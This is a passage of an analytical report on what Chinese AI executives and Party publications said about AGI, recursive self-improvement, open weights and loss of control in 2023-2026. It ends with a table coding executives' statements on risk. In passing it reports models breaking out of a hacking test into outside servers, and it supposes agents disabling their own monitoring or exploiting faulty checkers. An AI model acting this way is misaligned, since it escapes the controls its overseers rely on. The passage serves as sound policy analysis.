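In a single answer, Liang puts the delay at 12 months, 12 to 18 months, 6 to 12 months, and two years. Koutian Wu concludes that nobody can work out a catch-up date from these figures. Liang aims to use a larger fraction of America's compute and shorten the delay to six months or even three.

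In 2024, Liang estimated that Chinese developers needed four times as much compute as the best foreign ones to get the same result. The new claim seems to reverse this, but a company that arrives a year later can use methods that others have tested. Lower spending therefore doesn't prove that the company is more efficient at discovering anything new.

Liang was optimistic about Chinese chips. Nvidia's strongest protection has been CUDA, the software that programmers use to run AI on its chips. DeepSeek works with TileLang, a programming language that makes this kind of code much quicker to write, and Liang expected it to help engineers build equivalent tools for Huawei's chips. He said the loss in efficiency was only 1 or 2%, and predicted that within a year everyone would see that the software works. He expected the hardware to remain behind, with four Huawei 950s matching one GB300 two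 years later, and production to remain too low until at least 2028.

Investors asked more questions about this than about anything else, according to ChinaTalk. ChinaTalk also translates a remark that DeepSeek can "acquire some noncompliant chips" and therefore needs Huawei's chips less than larger companies do. Liang doesn't say which chips or rules he means, and an unconfirmed machine transcript isn't enough to establish that DeepSeek broke any rules.

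### Open weights and the missing dangers

Liang says DeepSeek's strongest model will probably have open weights, because he sees no benefit in keeping it closed. DeepSeek would publish the same model it runs itself, and he offers to help even competitors get it working. He thinks DeepSeek loses nothing by this at its current prices, since other companies can't run the model as cheaply, though they could undercut DeepSeek if it charged a hundred times its costs.

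Liang doesn't say whether DeepSeek would still publish a model that could develop its own successor. If DeepSeek did, anyone with enough chips could use the model to develop a successor.

The full Chinese text supports ChinaTalk's finding that the dangers of AGI never come up. The word for risk (风险) appears in three passages, which discuss the cost of buying hardware, the chance of failing to reach AGI and the possibility that employees will leave. Liang says DeepSeek began with great goodwill towards the world and wants AI to be cheap and useful. He describes AI that could replace every employee as a technical milestone and doesn't discuss what would happen to the employees. He treats hallucination, a model's tendency to make things up, as a product problem that isn't a priority.

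Liang mentioned no money or staff for safety and no result that would make him delay or withhold a model. He promised to spare no effort to push the limit of scaling higher. None of the investors asked about danger either, but Liang spoke for about two and a half hours before taking questions. His silence about danger is more significant than it was in the earlier interviews because he now described a stage at which AI takes over its own development, which was not in his plans then.

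## The World Artificial Intelligence Conference as a platform, 2023 to 2026

Two months after Liang Wenfeng met investors, Xi Jinping spoke about the risks of AI at the World Artificial Intelligence Conference (WAIC) in Shanghai. Political leaders, AI companies and safety researchers attend this annual event, which makes it an unusually good occasion for company leaders to talk about risk.

### Who runs the conference and why companies attend

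*Xi Bids for Global Leadership at 2026 World AI Conference* (Thome, 2026) reports that Shanghai's government launched the conference in 2018 with the approval of central government bodies. It is still largely the city's event, and Shanghai's Party secretary, Chen Jining, presided over the 2026 opening. Sinica's *Samm Sacks and Paul Triolo on WAIC 2026, Xi's AI Speech* (2026) contrasts it with the Wuzhen conference, which the national internet regulator runs and where Eddie Wu spoke in 2025.

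The 2026 event attracted 1,568 experts, including 432 foreign speakers, according to Shanghai Municipal Government's *WAIC 2026 seals major deals, deepens global ties* (2026). There were more than 140 forums, so it isn't hard for a company to get a speaking slot, but the main forum on the first day is much more selective. Robin Li of Baidu and Pony Ma of Tencent are among the founders who have spoken at past conferences.

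Companies attend the conference to find customers and meet officials. The 2026 exhibition had 1,117 exhibitors, and Moonshot offered visitors a chance to win free tokens if they followed it on social media. Samm Sacks, a specialist in Chinese technology policy, writes in DigiChina's forum on the conference that officials use careful language on stage, and that companies interpret this language and may benefit from aligning with it. Local governments also offer startups office space, some compute and access to city and provincial leaders. *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies often describe that access as the most valuable benefit.

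### Three settings

Political leaders open the conference. In 2026 the speakers were Xi, the president of Kazakhstan, the prime ministers of Cambodia and Thailand, and the UN secretary-general, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Attends the Opening Ceremony* (2026). They talked about cooperation, development and keeping AI under control. Xi did not mention AGI, and the term does not appear in the official summary of Premier Li Qiang's opening speech in 2025.

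Company leaders speak at the main forum and at events on specific industries. They may name AGI as a goal, but they mostly talk about products, costs and uses.

People discuss AGI and its dangers together at the conference's safety forums. *Special Edition* (2025), a report by the Beijing AI safety organisation Concordia AI, counts 16 forums on safety and governance that year, one more than in 2024. In 2025 the conference also held its first plenary session on safety. Yu Xiaohui, who heads a state think tank on information technology, warned there that people could misuse advanced AI to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

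At the science plenary on the same day, Zhou Bowen, director of the state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory, proposed five levels of AGI and, unlike Zhipu, attached safety standards to them. A fourth-level system would outperform 99% of human experts in many fields, and Zhou said it should be able to reflect on its own behaviour to stay safe.

The settings overlap, however. In 2025 Zheng Nanning, a computer scientist who had briefed the Politburo that April, spoke at the main forum. He warned that AI in charge of its own training would develop faster and could become impossible for humans to predict or control.

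### The state's proposals, from 2023 to 2025

Premier Li Qiang opened the 2024 conference. No official of his rank had attended in 2023. The organisers issued a declaration at the 2024 conference on developing AI and keeping it safe, and Robin Li made his case for applications there.

In July 2025 Li Qiang proposed a world AI cooperation organisation, with its headquarters tentatively in Shanghai. It was meant to encourage joint innovation, help poorer countries gain access to AI and coordinate its governance. The conference also released a Global AI Governance Action Plan with 13 points, which Geopolitechs (2025) translates in full. Most concern development, including data, energy use and public services. The tenth covers safety, and its main proposals are:

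- assessing risks and setting up systems to test for them
- sharing information about threats and preparing for emergencies
- spending more on research to make AI safer and easier to understand
- tracing how people use AI, to prevent misuse.

The plan also provides for safety standards in open-source communities, which would matter to almost every company in this comparison. But it doesn't mention AGI, limit what companies may build or name a body to carry out the proposals. Concordia AI points out that the conference issued the plan, not the central government directly. A company could therefore welcome the whole plan without changing what it does.

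The organisation formed more quickly, and 29 countries signed its founding agreement on 16 July 2026. None of them was a major Western democracy. Its early work is mainly training and infrastructure for developing countries, so it doesn't yet oversee the companies that build frontier models.

### Yan Junjie's keynote in 2025

Yan Junjie of MiniMax spoke at the same main forum as Zheng. Both discussed AI that helps to build AI, but Yan treated it as good news. According to MiniMax's transcript, he said that AI supported or generated over 70% of the company's code and 90% of its data analysis. He also said that as models improve, they help people build better ones, and that he saw no sign of a limit.

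He did discuss the danger of monopoly, but gave three reasons why it wouldn't happen: companies train their models towards different goals, such as reliability or imagination; advanced applications increasingly combine several specialised models; and open-source models are catching up with closed ones.

The second reason is the weakest, because one company could own all the specialised models in an application. When he explained the first reason, Yan used "alignment" to mean giving models different strengths and personalities. He didn't mean the safety problem that Geoffrey Hinton raised at the conference when he compared AI to a tiger cub that its owner can't control once it grows up.

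Yan also argued that AI would become affordable for everyone. The cost of running leading models had fallen about tenfold in a year, and he expected another tenfold fall within one or two years. But he said a chatbot conversation had used a few thousand tokens a year earlier, while one session with an agent could now use millions. If use per session rises a thousandfold while the price per token falls tenfold, the session costs a hundred times as much. An agent may do far more valuable work, but lower token prices alone don't make agents affordable.

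Yan ended with AGI, which he did not define. TMTPost's *AI Will Become More Accessible, and AGI Is Inevitable, Says MiniMax CEO* (2025) reports that he said AGI is bound to be achieved. His claim is a little weaker in MiniMax's English transcript, where he says he believes AGI "will become a reality" but begins the next sentence with "If AGI is achieved". He said that no single company would build it alone and that it should belong to everyone. By cooperation he mainly meant building AGI together with users, not agreeing on limits with other developers.

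He didn't mention loss of control, money or staff for safety, or any reason to delay or withhold a model.

### The model companies in 2026

The World Artificial Intelligence Conference Committee's *2026 WAIC Opened with Focus on Global AI Co-development* (2026) names only one main forum speaker from a company that builds large language models. Yin Qi, the chairman of StepFun, gave a morning keynote in which he described AI agents with physical bodies transforming industry. He said these agents would need operating systems built around models, better hardware and worldwide networks.

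Yin also chairs Qianli Technology, which works on smart cars, so this future would be good for both of his companies. At the conference, StepFun showed a phone whose software can coordinate actions across several apps, and an agent for cars.

The committee's one-sentence summary of Yin's speech presents his idea as a plan for industry. It mentions neither AGI nor risk, and its only reference to cooperation is the worldwide networks. Yin may have said more in the speech itself. In January 2026 he had linked the same subject to AGI, calling the combination of AI with physical space "a necessary path toward ultimate AGI" (translated by Tech Buzz China, 2026).

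Other companies used the event without giving a prominent speech. Moonshot released Kimi K3 the day before the opening and promised to publish its weights later that month. China Daily's *AI integration, wider use will empower industries* (2026) reports that the heads of two chip companies did speak about cooperation at the main forum. One wanted Chinese AI startups to work together more closely on chips, and the other wanted industries to bring their problems to technology companies.

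Alvin Wang Graylin, a contributor to *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, heard more about AGI in conversation than the organisers reported from the stage. He found that people at Chinese laboratories define it as AI "smart enough to do human work" and consider it one of several long-term goals. He also reports that DeepSeek now sees multimodality as a prerequisite for AGI. This is hard to reconcile with the leaked transcript from May, in which Liang treats images and sound as mainly relevant to products. Graylin doesn't say who told him, so it's uncertain whether Liang has changed his mind.

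According to Graylin, the laboratories generally treat safety as complying with rules, not as research worth doing for its own sake. Several people told him that American chip restrictions make AI less safe because a laboratory short of compute is more likely to test less thoroughly. Testing uses compute, but a laboratory that received more chips could use them all to train a larger model.

### Xi Jinping's speech in July 2026

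Xi attended the conference in person for the first time on 17 July 2026. He asked how people can "get along with thinking machines" (Xi 2026, *Full text*, official English version). His answer was laws, technical monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses. Eddie Wu had raised a similar question in his 2025 keynote, but his answer was optimistic and focused on productivity.

Xi said countries should take seriously the "inherent and secondary risks" of AI (内生和衍生风险). He didn't define the Chinese terms, which mean risks that arise from within and risks that derive from something else. An agent that disables its own monitoring would be a natural example of an inherent risk. Fraud using AI-generated voices, or unemployment caused by automation, would be secondary. Near the end, he called for people to "constantly refine measures to forestall loss of control".

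Specialists disagree about how much this language means:

- **Rebecca Arcesati**, of the Mercator Institute for China Studies, thinks "inherent" risks could refer to flaws in how models are designed. She says this was Xi's first known mention of loss of control specifically from AI. But she isn't convinced that China's leaders share the international safety community's concern about alignment.
- **Xiaomeng Lu**, of the consultancy Eurasia Group, notices that Xi gave risk a prominent place, whereas leaders used to mention it briefly near the end. She thinks officials are taking model safety more seriously because Chinese models are approaching the frontier.
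- **Kristy Loke**, who studies China's AI governance, thinks the two terms overlap with Western concerns about misalignment and misuse.
- **Kendra Schaefer** expects more testing before release and stricter rules on what companies can publish.

Chinese officials have long wanted AI to be "controllable" (可控), a term that can also refer to political control, cybersecurity or a preference for domestic technology. "Loss of control" (失控) is harder to read as a concern about foreign suppliers, but it could still cover several kinds of failure, and Xi didn't say that an AI system might resist correction.

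Paul Triolo, who writes on Chinese technology policy, calls Xi's remarks on safety groundbreaking, but Graylin thinks regulators still focus on information security and political content. They are partly describing different people, since Triolo's evidence comes mainly from research institutes and Graylin's from companies and contacts close to the regulators. By September, Concordia AI had reported that China's AI regulator had flagged loss-of-control and biological risks, which somewhat qualifies Graylin's account.

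Xi also encouraged open source in a line that repeated existing policy. He didn't discuss what a company should do if it released an open-weights model that turned out to be dangerous.

### The Party essay before the speech

Just before the speech, the Party journal *Qiushi* published *让技术永远成为人的工具* ("Let technology always remain a tool of humans") under the pen name Wen Ping. The online version is dated 15 July, although Arcesati says the article appeared the day before Xi spoke.

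Wen Ping worries that people will give up their judgment and accept whatever an algorithm produces. AI might decide who gets information, resources and opportunities, while the public cannot understand or challenge its decisions. People would then become "data nodes" instead of masters of the technology. The essay recommends new laws, ethics reviews from research to use, and clear legal responsibility for companies.

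This is also a loss of human control, but it can happen even when an AI system works exactly as its designers intended. For example, a bank could lose control in Wen Ping's sense if its staff approved every loan decision an algorithm made. Arcesati concludes from the essay that the Party may be adopting a broader idea of control that includes preserving human judgment and power.

Citing Marx, Wen Ping insists in the essay that AI remains an extension of human intellect, however complex it becomes. This is hard to reconcile with Eddie Wu's third stage, in which AI improves itself and surpasses humans. Wen Ping also criticises unnamed people who exaggerate the importance of algorithms, data and computing power. A company leader who wanted to echo official language could easily describe AI as a useful tool, but would find it harder to talk about superintelligence.

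### Who was behind the safety documents

| Document | Produced by | Companies' part in it |
|---|---|---|
| Global AI Governance Action Plan, 2025 | The conference, with state support | No company signatories |
| Updated Chinese industry safety commitments, 2025 | A state think tank and an association of AI safety institutions | 22 signatories |
| Frontier AI Risk Management Framework, 2025 | Shanghai AI Laboratory and Concordia AI | No company signatories |
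| Shanghai Consensus, 2025 | Scientists and policy experts | A co-founder of StepFun signed |
| Initiative on trust between AI agents, 2026 | National internet regulator | No company signatories reported |
| Updated Frontier AI Risk Monitoring Platform, 2026 | Concordia AI | Companies' models are tested |

The only document with broad company support was the new version of the December 2024 industry commitments. Concordia AI counts five new signatories beyond the original 17: the phone makers Honor and Vivo, the security firms Sangfor and Qi An-Xin, and the telecoms company ZTE. None of the five is a leading developer of large models. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* notes that DeepSeek was absent from the second round. The signatories now promise to prevent risks in "frontier fields", without defining those fields or setting a threshold for withholding a model.

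The Shanghai AI Laboratory's framework is far more specific, with red lines and earlier warning signs for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons, deception and uncontrolled AI research. The laboratory and its partners also tested 18 leading models against them. But Triolo finds little public evidence that the laboratory can demand access to a company's model before release, so its red lines bind only companies that choose to adopt them.

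The Shanghai Consensus came out of a separate meeting of scientists just before the 2025 conference. Its signatories warned that future AI systems might deceive people and escape their control. They wanted developers to test models thoroughly before deployment, with outside assessors, and to tell governments when a model reached a dangerous level of ability. The signatories included Hinton and Zhu Yibo, a co-founder of StepFun.

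### Whether the conference changes what company leaders say

Zhu's signature is the best evidence that the conference draws out safety statements company leaders wouldn't otherwise make, but it is limited because he signed at a scientists' meeting and neither StepFun's chief executive nor its chairman joined him. Sixth Tone (2025) also lists Han Xinyi, chief executive of the payments company Ant Group, among industry leaders who wanted developers to put safety and fairness alongside innovation. That request concerns the use of AI in sensitive services more than the dangers of AGI.

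The main stage seems to have had little effect on what leaders said. Yan said less about danger there than MiniMax told investors in its prospectus a few months later. Other leaders' strongest statements also came from elsewhere, including the open letter Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed and Lin Junyang's warning at AGI-Next about agents.

Company leaders may focus on their products at the conference because officials and scientists already talk about risk there. They may also see little benefit in telling their regulators that those products could become uncontrollable. Yin must have prepared his 2026 keynote before Xi spoke that morning, so it can't show whether company leaders would start talking about loss of control once Xi had done so.

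## Self-improving AI and risks to survival in the statements of autumn 2026

In the months after Xi's speech, company leaders spoke more openly about AI that improves itself, mostly describing it as a technical plan, while Party and state publications grew more explicit about AI escaping human control. In November the Party journal *Qiushi* published an essay that mentioned a threat to human survival.

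### Zhipu's "fully self-training" model

Zhipu used the phrase "fully self training" in July 2026 but did not define it for investors until September. At a results meeting on 31 August, an analyst raised the suspicion that the company could "only do post-training", because GLM-5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 all used a base model that Zhipu had finished in January. Tang Jie replied that Zhipu had deliberately put its limited compute where it did the most good. *智谱回应“只会后训练”质疑* (每经网, 2026) reports that Zhipu is aiming for "self-evolution" (自进化) with its next generation, GLM-6.0.

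At the same meeting, Zhipu's chairman, Liu Debing, listed five stages of AI: chat, coding, agents, "co-work" and "Autonomous AI", whose Chinese name means self-evolving AI. Zhipu placed itself between coding and co-work, two stages short of the last. This is at least the company's third such scale. Its assessment of progress is more modest than Zhang Peng's, which already placed models about midway through self-learning.

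The definition appeared in a fundraising announcement of 12 September, which 量子位's *智谱提前剧透GLM-6.0* examines. Each new GLM model will train in environments that the previous one built, and the loop has three parts:

1. **Data.** Models play against each other to produce examples. Rules, test runs and other models check the results, people inspect a sample, and the best examples go into training.
2. **Environments.** Agents collect real tasks, attempt them, write programs that check the answers, and confirm that each task can be solved.
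3. **Infrastructure.** The model helps to write and tune the software that trains and runs it.

"Fully" is an exaggeration, since people still inspect some of the data. In the second part, if the old model writes a checking program that accepts a wrong answer, the new model will learn to give that answer. If 1% of 100,000 checking programs are faulty and people inspect 1,000 at random, they will find about ten faulty ones and miss about 990, though they will learn how common the fault is.

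Zhipu expected to raise about HK$39.3 billion. Both 量子位 and 凤凰网's *唐杰发文：智谱实现了RSI的最小循环* (2026) report that 60% of this is for recursive self-improvement, but that portion also covers the next base model and the computing equipment to train and run it. The rest is for acquisitions, expansion and working capital. None of the three portions is specifically for safety, though some safety work could fall under model research. The definition also leaves out the security constraints that Zhipu had promised in July. Zhipu was selling the new shares at HK$714, less than half the July price, so it had a strong reason to offer investors an exciting plan.

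### The smallest loop

Tang gave an example of the third part in a post on X on 17 September. An agent running on GLM-5.3 had tuned the software that serves another model, GLM-5.3-Flash, on more than 100,000 Chinese AI chips. Two weeks after its first run on those chips, GLM-5.3-Flash was handling all its normal traffic, and the system could process about three times as much as at the start.

Accounts differ on how much of this the agent did. Yicai credits it with most of the work, while APPSO's *智谱首个 RSI 成果发布，10 万国产卡用 GLM 造 GLM* says it analysed bottlenecks, proposed improvements and made some of the code changes. Tang wrote that the agent seldom got stuck on writing code, and more often on working out why performance had worsened. A report that the system is 20% slower doesn't identify the faulty part, and a full test takes hours. Zhipu's engineers therefore built quick tests to show whether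 a calculation was correct, where time was being spent and which option worked best under which conditions. Using these tests, the agent found that one data transfer was holding up other work, and reduced the overhead from over 30% to under 1%.

This made a model cheaper to run without making it more intelligent. Lower running costs could still speed up research, because reinforcement learning requires running a model an enormous number of times. The loop would be more strongly recursive if Zhipu also trained the agent's successor on the tasks the agent completed, which Yicai reports as a possibility.

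Tang wrote that Zhipu was still far from recursive self-improvement but that "the smallest loop" already existed. He added that people still set the goals, build the feedback and review every high-risk change. He was describing how engineers' jobs were changing, but human review is also a safeguard. It is more specific than anything Eddie Wu said in 2025 about a self-improving stage of AI.

By early November Tang had gone further. *China's self-improving AI advances towards AGI* (Li, 2026) reports that he called recursive self-improvement a critical path to AGI and said it created new risks for human oversight. Few Chinese executives have warned of dangers in technology their own company is trying to build.

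### Tencent's long game and DeepSeek's opponent

In *Trump on superintelligence*, Jacques Thibodeau (jacquesthibs, 2026) quotes Yao Shunyu of Tencent as calling recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". This is consistent with Yao's remarks at AGI-Next in January, when he described self-learning as a gradual change already under way. If AI can write code, and AI research consists largely of code, having AI help with the research is a small step. But a simple idea can still have drastic results, and Yao's remark reveals little about how far he expects self-improvement to go or whether he thinks people could control it.

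On 5 June, at a Tencent Cloud conference, Yao had called AI "a long-term game, with the second half of the race just starting". *Tencent’s AI chief dismisses lag concerns, says race a ‘long-term game’* (Deng, 2026) reports that he was answering worries that Tencent was slow. Yao compared AI to personal computers in the 1970s and said a world in which ChatGPT and Claude Code were the only super apps would be "very bleak". He recommended honesty about shortcomings and patience in correcting them. He was talking about patience in winning customers, and didn't propose delaying any model because of the harm it might do.

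Self-improvement makes that patience riskier for Tencent. If AI's ability, by some measure, doubles every year, a company six months behind has about 71% of the leader's ability. If self-improvement shortens the doubling time to three months, the same delay leaves it with 25%. Yao's position is therefore easiest to defend if self-improvement stays slow, or if customers care about more than having the best model. In January, however, he argued that businesses would pay much more for the best model.

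Gao Xi, a research engineer at DeepSeek, was less worried about being second. At the World Internet Conference in Wuzhen on 3 November, Gao said the opponent in AI competition is "not other model developers but the passing time", according to Yicai Global's *DeepSeek Open-Sources New Inference Framework to Help AGI Arrive Faster*. To help AGI arrive sooner, DeepSeek had just published DeepInfer, the software that runs its models for large numbers of users. Gao said that discoveries such as medical breakthroughs would benefit everyone, and that nobody would care which firm had built AGI.

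This is close to Liang Wenfeng's case for openness, but more urgent. It removes one common reason for cutting corners on safety, the fear that a rival will build AGI first. But it also makes any delay a loss, including time spent on testing. And people would care a great deal which firm built AGI if one firm's system was safe and another's wasn't.

Liu Dayiheng, who leads Alibaba's Qwen models, was more cautious at the same conference. He said open models carry risks, mainly because a release cannot be undone and the model no longer has outside protections around it. He thought restricting open models would hardly solve the problem. He instead recommended laws, industry standards and protective infrastructure, which would leave much of the solution to people outside Alibaba.

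### The *Qiushi* essay

On 16 November, *Qiushi* published *如何应对人工智能全球治理的现实挑战* ("How to respond to the practical challenges of global AI governance") under the name Qing Yuan (2026). The essay's argument has three parts.

In the first part, on challenges, Qing Yuan writes that AI develops by "autonomous iteration", which makes it hard for regulators to keep up, and that its risks cross borders. Examples include faked recordings of politicians, automated attacks on water and power systems, and military AI that could escalate a conflict by mistake. Qing Yuan then writes that frontier models already show signs of escaping human constraints. During an "intelligence explosion" (智能爆发), AI might develop goals that differ from what people expect, and there might even be "major safety risks that threaten human survival" (威胁人类生存的重大安全风险).

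In the second part, Qing Yuan argues that international governance is too slow, fragmented and weakly enforced, and blames unnamed countries for export controls and exclusive clubs. The third part proposes red lines, shared tools for detecting risks, help for poorer countries and room for companies to experiment. Since rival countries are unlikely to agree on everything soon, Qing Yuan recommends that they begin with less sensitive subjects such as climate warnings and disaster relief.

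The remedies are much milder than the danger. Cooperation on flood warnings might build trust, but it wouldn't stop a model from pursuing its own goals. Qing Yuan doesn't propose slowing development, requiring self-improving models to pass a test, or setting a point at which a company must stop. The red lines might eventually provide such limits, but the essay doesn't say where they should be.

### "Explosion" or "burst"

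智能爆发 can be translated as "intelligence explosion", the term for a runaway process in which AI builds ever better AI. Thibodeau notes that some Chinese readers understand it more loosely, as an "intelligence burst". The second word, 爆发, also describes volcanic eruptions and sudden outbreaks, and 爆炸 is a closer equivalent of "explosion". On the looser reading, Qing Yuan could mean just a period of very fast progress.

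The rest of the essay supports the stronger translation. Qing Yuan says advanced agents already show "continuous self-evolution" (持续自我进化) and that their abilities are hard to predict, which is close to the idea behind an intelligence explosion. The warning about survival is the same in both translations, but they differ on whether Qing Yuan thinks self-improvement would be the cause.

### A policy signal or the journal's own view

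Thibodeau reports that Matt Sheehan, a specialist in Chinese AI policy, calls the passage the strongest language on existential risk to appear in such an authoritative outlet. But Thibodeau acknowledges that readers may take it as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

There are good reasons to see it as a signal. The third part repeats almost word for word Xi's July call for laws, monitoring, early warnings and emergency responses, as translated in ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment*. The warning also followed several others. In July, OpenAI's models broke out of a hacking test and entered Hugging Face's servers. Zhong Yan (2026) then wrote in *谁来背人工智能可能失控这口“锅”？*, on *Qiushi*'s website, that more and more people considered loss of control a real risk. Rao (2026) reports in *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development* that in September the minister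 of state security published an essay listing six main risks from AI, including a threat to the political regime. The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reports that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the dangers that Anthropic's researchers warned about.

However, official publications didn't all agree. *人工智能越强，我们越需要什么* (Yang Jianlei, 2026), published in June in *Qiushi*'s sister journal, said that panic about machines replacing people was a misunderstanding, because AI is a tool with no independent consciousness. *最该被恐惧的，是手握“致命武器”的人* (Yu Yongjie, 2026), published in September in *Beijing Youth Daily*, argued that people should fear those who control AI more than AI itself. It attributed China's greater optimism to the state's ability to restrain such people.

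The survival passage probably shows that Party writers are now allowed to discuss this danger openly, which is a real change. It is weaker evidence that the government will act on the danger, because it is only one passage in a long essay about international governance and sets no rule. The date may also matter, because Xi met Donald Trump in Shenzhen three days later and a warning about shared dangers was useful preparation for talks about AI.

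The official position on slowing down was much more consistent. Zhong Yan wrote that refusing to develop AI was certainly not the answer, but asked leading companies worldwide to proceed prudently and add guardrails. The clearest case in the official press for going slowly came from Zeng Yi, a scientist at the Chinese Academy of Sciences. In February, China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) carried an interview with him under the headline "Better slow than sorry".

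### Whether company leaders responded

| Month in 2026 | Companies | Party and state publications |
|---|---|---|
| July | Zhipu announces "fully self training" models | *Qiushi*'s website treats loss of control as a real risk |
| September | Zhipu reports its smallest loop, and Alibaba its Qwen3.8-Max experiment | The state security minister lists six risks |
| October | Moonshot limits a model's hacking skills, and ByteDance starts a safety department | China's commerce ministry proposes AI export controls partly to prevent misuse |
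| November | Tang warns about human oversight | *Qiushi* warns about human survival |

There is no clear sign that any company leader responded to the essay in the three weeks after it appeared. Tang gave his warning two weeks before the essay. Eddie Wu's reported remarks to analysts three days after it were about chips, and the danger Zhu Wenjia described in a December speech was that ByteDance would fall behind.

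Executives may have seen no need to answer the essay, which was mainly about relations between governments and placed no new duty on companies. They may also have preferred to wait for a regulation before discussing how they would comply.

### Moonshot removes cyberattack material

In October, several weeks before the essay, Moonshot did limit a model because of the harm it might do. It removed cyberattack material from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which lowered the model's score on a hacking test.

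This counts as safety restraint. It was also a concrete step, whereas Yang Zhilin had promised only unspecified safety measures in 2024.

The restraint was limited, because a model that has seen no hacking material can still use general programming skill to find software flaws. Tang said in August that Zhipu was transferring its models' coding abilities to security work, and that the models had helped find 2,436 flaws in 269 projects.

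Moonshot then published the weights on 4 November, so anyone with suitable data could try to train the missing skills back in. That takes more effort than removing a model's refusals, because the attacker has to supply the knowledge. But if someone succeeds, Moonshot can't withdraw the model. Liu had described this irreversibility in Wuzhen the day before the release.

Moonshot may also have had a commercial motive. ChinaTalk cites a July Reuters report that regulators were considering limits on foreign access to China's most advanced models. A company that sells abroad therefore has a reason to show that its models are less dangerous. Moonshot's decision reduced the risk of misuse by people, and had little to do with the risk of AI pursuing its own goals.

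### AGI without superintelligence

Thibodeau's impression is that Chinese AI companies are "AGI-pilled but not ASI-pilled", meaning convinced of AGI but not yet of superintelligence. He suspects that this affects how they think about risk. A company that expects AI to become roughly as capable as its employees will worry about misuse, mistakes and jobs. It has to consider whether anyone could still correct the AI only if it expects AI to become far more capable than people.

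Qian finds that Chinese scientists generally don't picture self-improvement as a rapid explosion driven by software alone. Much of the evidence fits this finding. Yao treats self-improvement as ordinary engineering, and Liang expects a gradual process without a critical point.

Alibaba is a counterexample. Its chief executive, Wu, said in a 2025 speech that AI "will certainly not stop at AGI" and would move towards a superintelligence "capable of iterative self-improvement" (translation by the newsletter High Capacity). A year later, Alibaba reported an experiment of this kind. Wu may be unusual, though. A writer for ChinaTalk who spent five weeks in China around the time of the speech found that AI was "everywhere, but also nowhere seriously".

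Thibodeau's suggestion is wrong about Wu's stated beliefs, because Wu predicts superintelligence. It may still be right if being convinced also means taking superintelligence seriously as a danger. A company that did so would presumably explain how people could stop a self-improving model, and Alibaba hasn't.

Zhang Peng of Zhipu signed a letter calling for a prohibition on superintelligence, so he evidently thinks it is possible enough to justify a ban. Yet his company is raising money for models that train their successors.

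## How often Chinese and American executives mention risk, safety spending and restraint

Zhang Peng signed a letter calling for a ban on superintelligence, but he said nothing about losing control of AI when Fang Sanwen interviewed him. An executive's record therefore depends on which occasions one counts. The table below compares 21 statements by 14 leaders of Chinese AI companies on the same seven questions.

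### How the table codes a statement

The table includes statements by founders, chief executives, chairmen and leaders of model research if a transcript or substantial report exists. When someone made the same statement more than once, the table uses the fullest version. It leaves out prospectuses, because lawyers write them, and second-hand remarks such as Zhang Yiming's.

- **Risk** means harm to people from AI, even if the speaker thought it unlikely. "Asked" means that an interviewer raised it. Losing money or falling behind a rival doesn't count.
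- **Safety money or staff** means a sum, a number of people or a named team. A general promise doesn't count.
- **Safety restraint** includes naming a result that would make a company delay, limit or withhold a model, even if this hasn't happened.
- **National aim** means something the speaker wanted for China, not just a comparison with America.

Liang Wenfeng's use of "restraint" (克制) is hard to classify. He meant it commercially, so the table lists it under commercial aims and gives "none" for safety restraint. Coding by keyword alone would have wrongly ranked him as the most cautious person in the table.

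Moonshot removed cyberattack material from a model's training for safety reasons, but no leader's speech in the table mentions this restraint. The table counts only statements, so it also omits ByteDance's advertisement for ten safety researchers. A table of actions would include at least one case of restraint and one safety team at Chinese companies.

| Speaker and date | Goal named | Date or odds | Risk named | Safety money or staff | Safety restraint | Commercial aim | National aim |
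|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Liang, May 2023 | AGI | None | Monopoly | None | None | None | None |
| Liang, July 2024 | AGI | 2, 5 or 10 years | None | None | None | Research first, profit later | Original Chinese innovation |
| Yang Zhilin, February 2024 | AGI | "Some degree" within 3 years | None, though asked | None | None | Users, advertising | None |
| Jiang Daxin, 2024 | AGI | None | None | None | None | Phones and cars | None |
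| Yang, 2025 | AGI | None | End of civilisation (asked) | None | None | General agents | None |
| Zhang Peng, interview with Fang | AGI | None | Jobs (asked) | None | None | Useful products at each stage | None |
| Yan Junjie, July 2025 | AGI | None | Monopoly | None | None | Affordable AI | None |
| Joe Tsai, September 2025 | Wide use of AI | AGI in about 20 years | Loss of control (asked) | None | None | Cloud services | None |
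| Eddie Wu, September 2025 | ASI | None; AGI "inevitable" | Privacy | None | None | Cloud services | None |
| Robin Li, November 2025 | Applications | None | Jobs | None | None | Applications | None |
| Tang Jie, January 2026 | AGI | None | None | None | None | Coding | Closing the gap with America |
| Yang, January 2026 | AGI | None | None | None | Opposed | None | None |
| Lin Junyang, January 2026 | Self-learning agents | 20% that a Chinese firm leads | Agents' own actions | None | None | Solving users' problems | None |
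| Yao Shunyu, January 2026 | Self-learning | "Quite high" chance that a Chinese firm leads | None | None | None | Charging for the best model | More original research |
| Kai-Fu Lee, early 2026 | AI that does 90% of tasks | 2 to 3 years | Runaway AI | None | None | AI for large companies | None |
| Yang, March 2026 | Upper limit of intelligence | None | None | None | None | None | A larger Chinese role in AI |
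| Liang, May 2026 (leaked) | AGI | None | None | None | None | A tiny share of a huge market | A shorter lag behind America |
| Wu, September 2026 | ASI | None | None | None | None | Cloud services | None |
| Tang, autumn 2026 | AGI through self-improvement | None | Weaker human oversight | None | None | Cheaper running costs | None |
| Liu Dayiheng, November 2026 | Open models | None | Irreversible release | None | None | None | None |
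| Zhu Wenjia, December 2026 | AGI | None | None | None | None | None | None |

Ten of the 21 statements name no harm. Two mention only monopoly, two mention only jobs, one mentions only privacy, and one mentions only that an open release can't be undone. Five are about AI that escapes human control or acts against people, and two of those were answers to an interviewer's question. No speaker gave a safety budget, a number of safety staff or a reason to hold a model back. Sixteen statements include a commercial aim, and five include a national one.

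The sample is small and selective. Liang and Yang account for a third of the statements, and four come from one summit. "None" is also less reliable for Yang's January talk, which is available in English only as a summary, than for Wu's 2025 keynote, which Geopolitechs translated in full.

### What five American executives said

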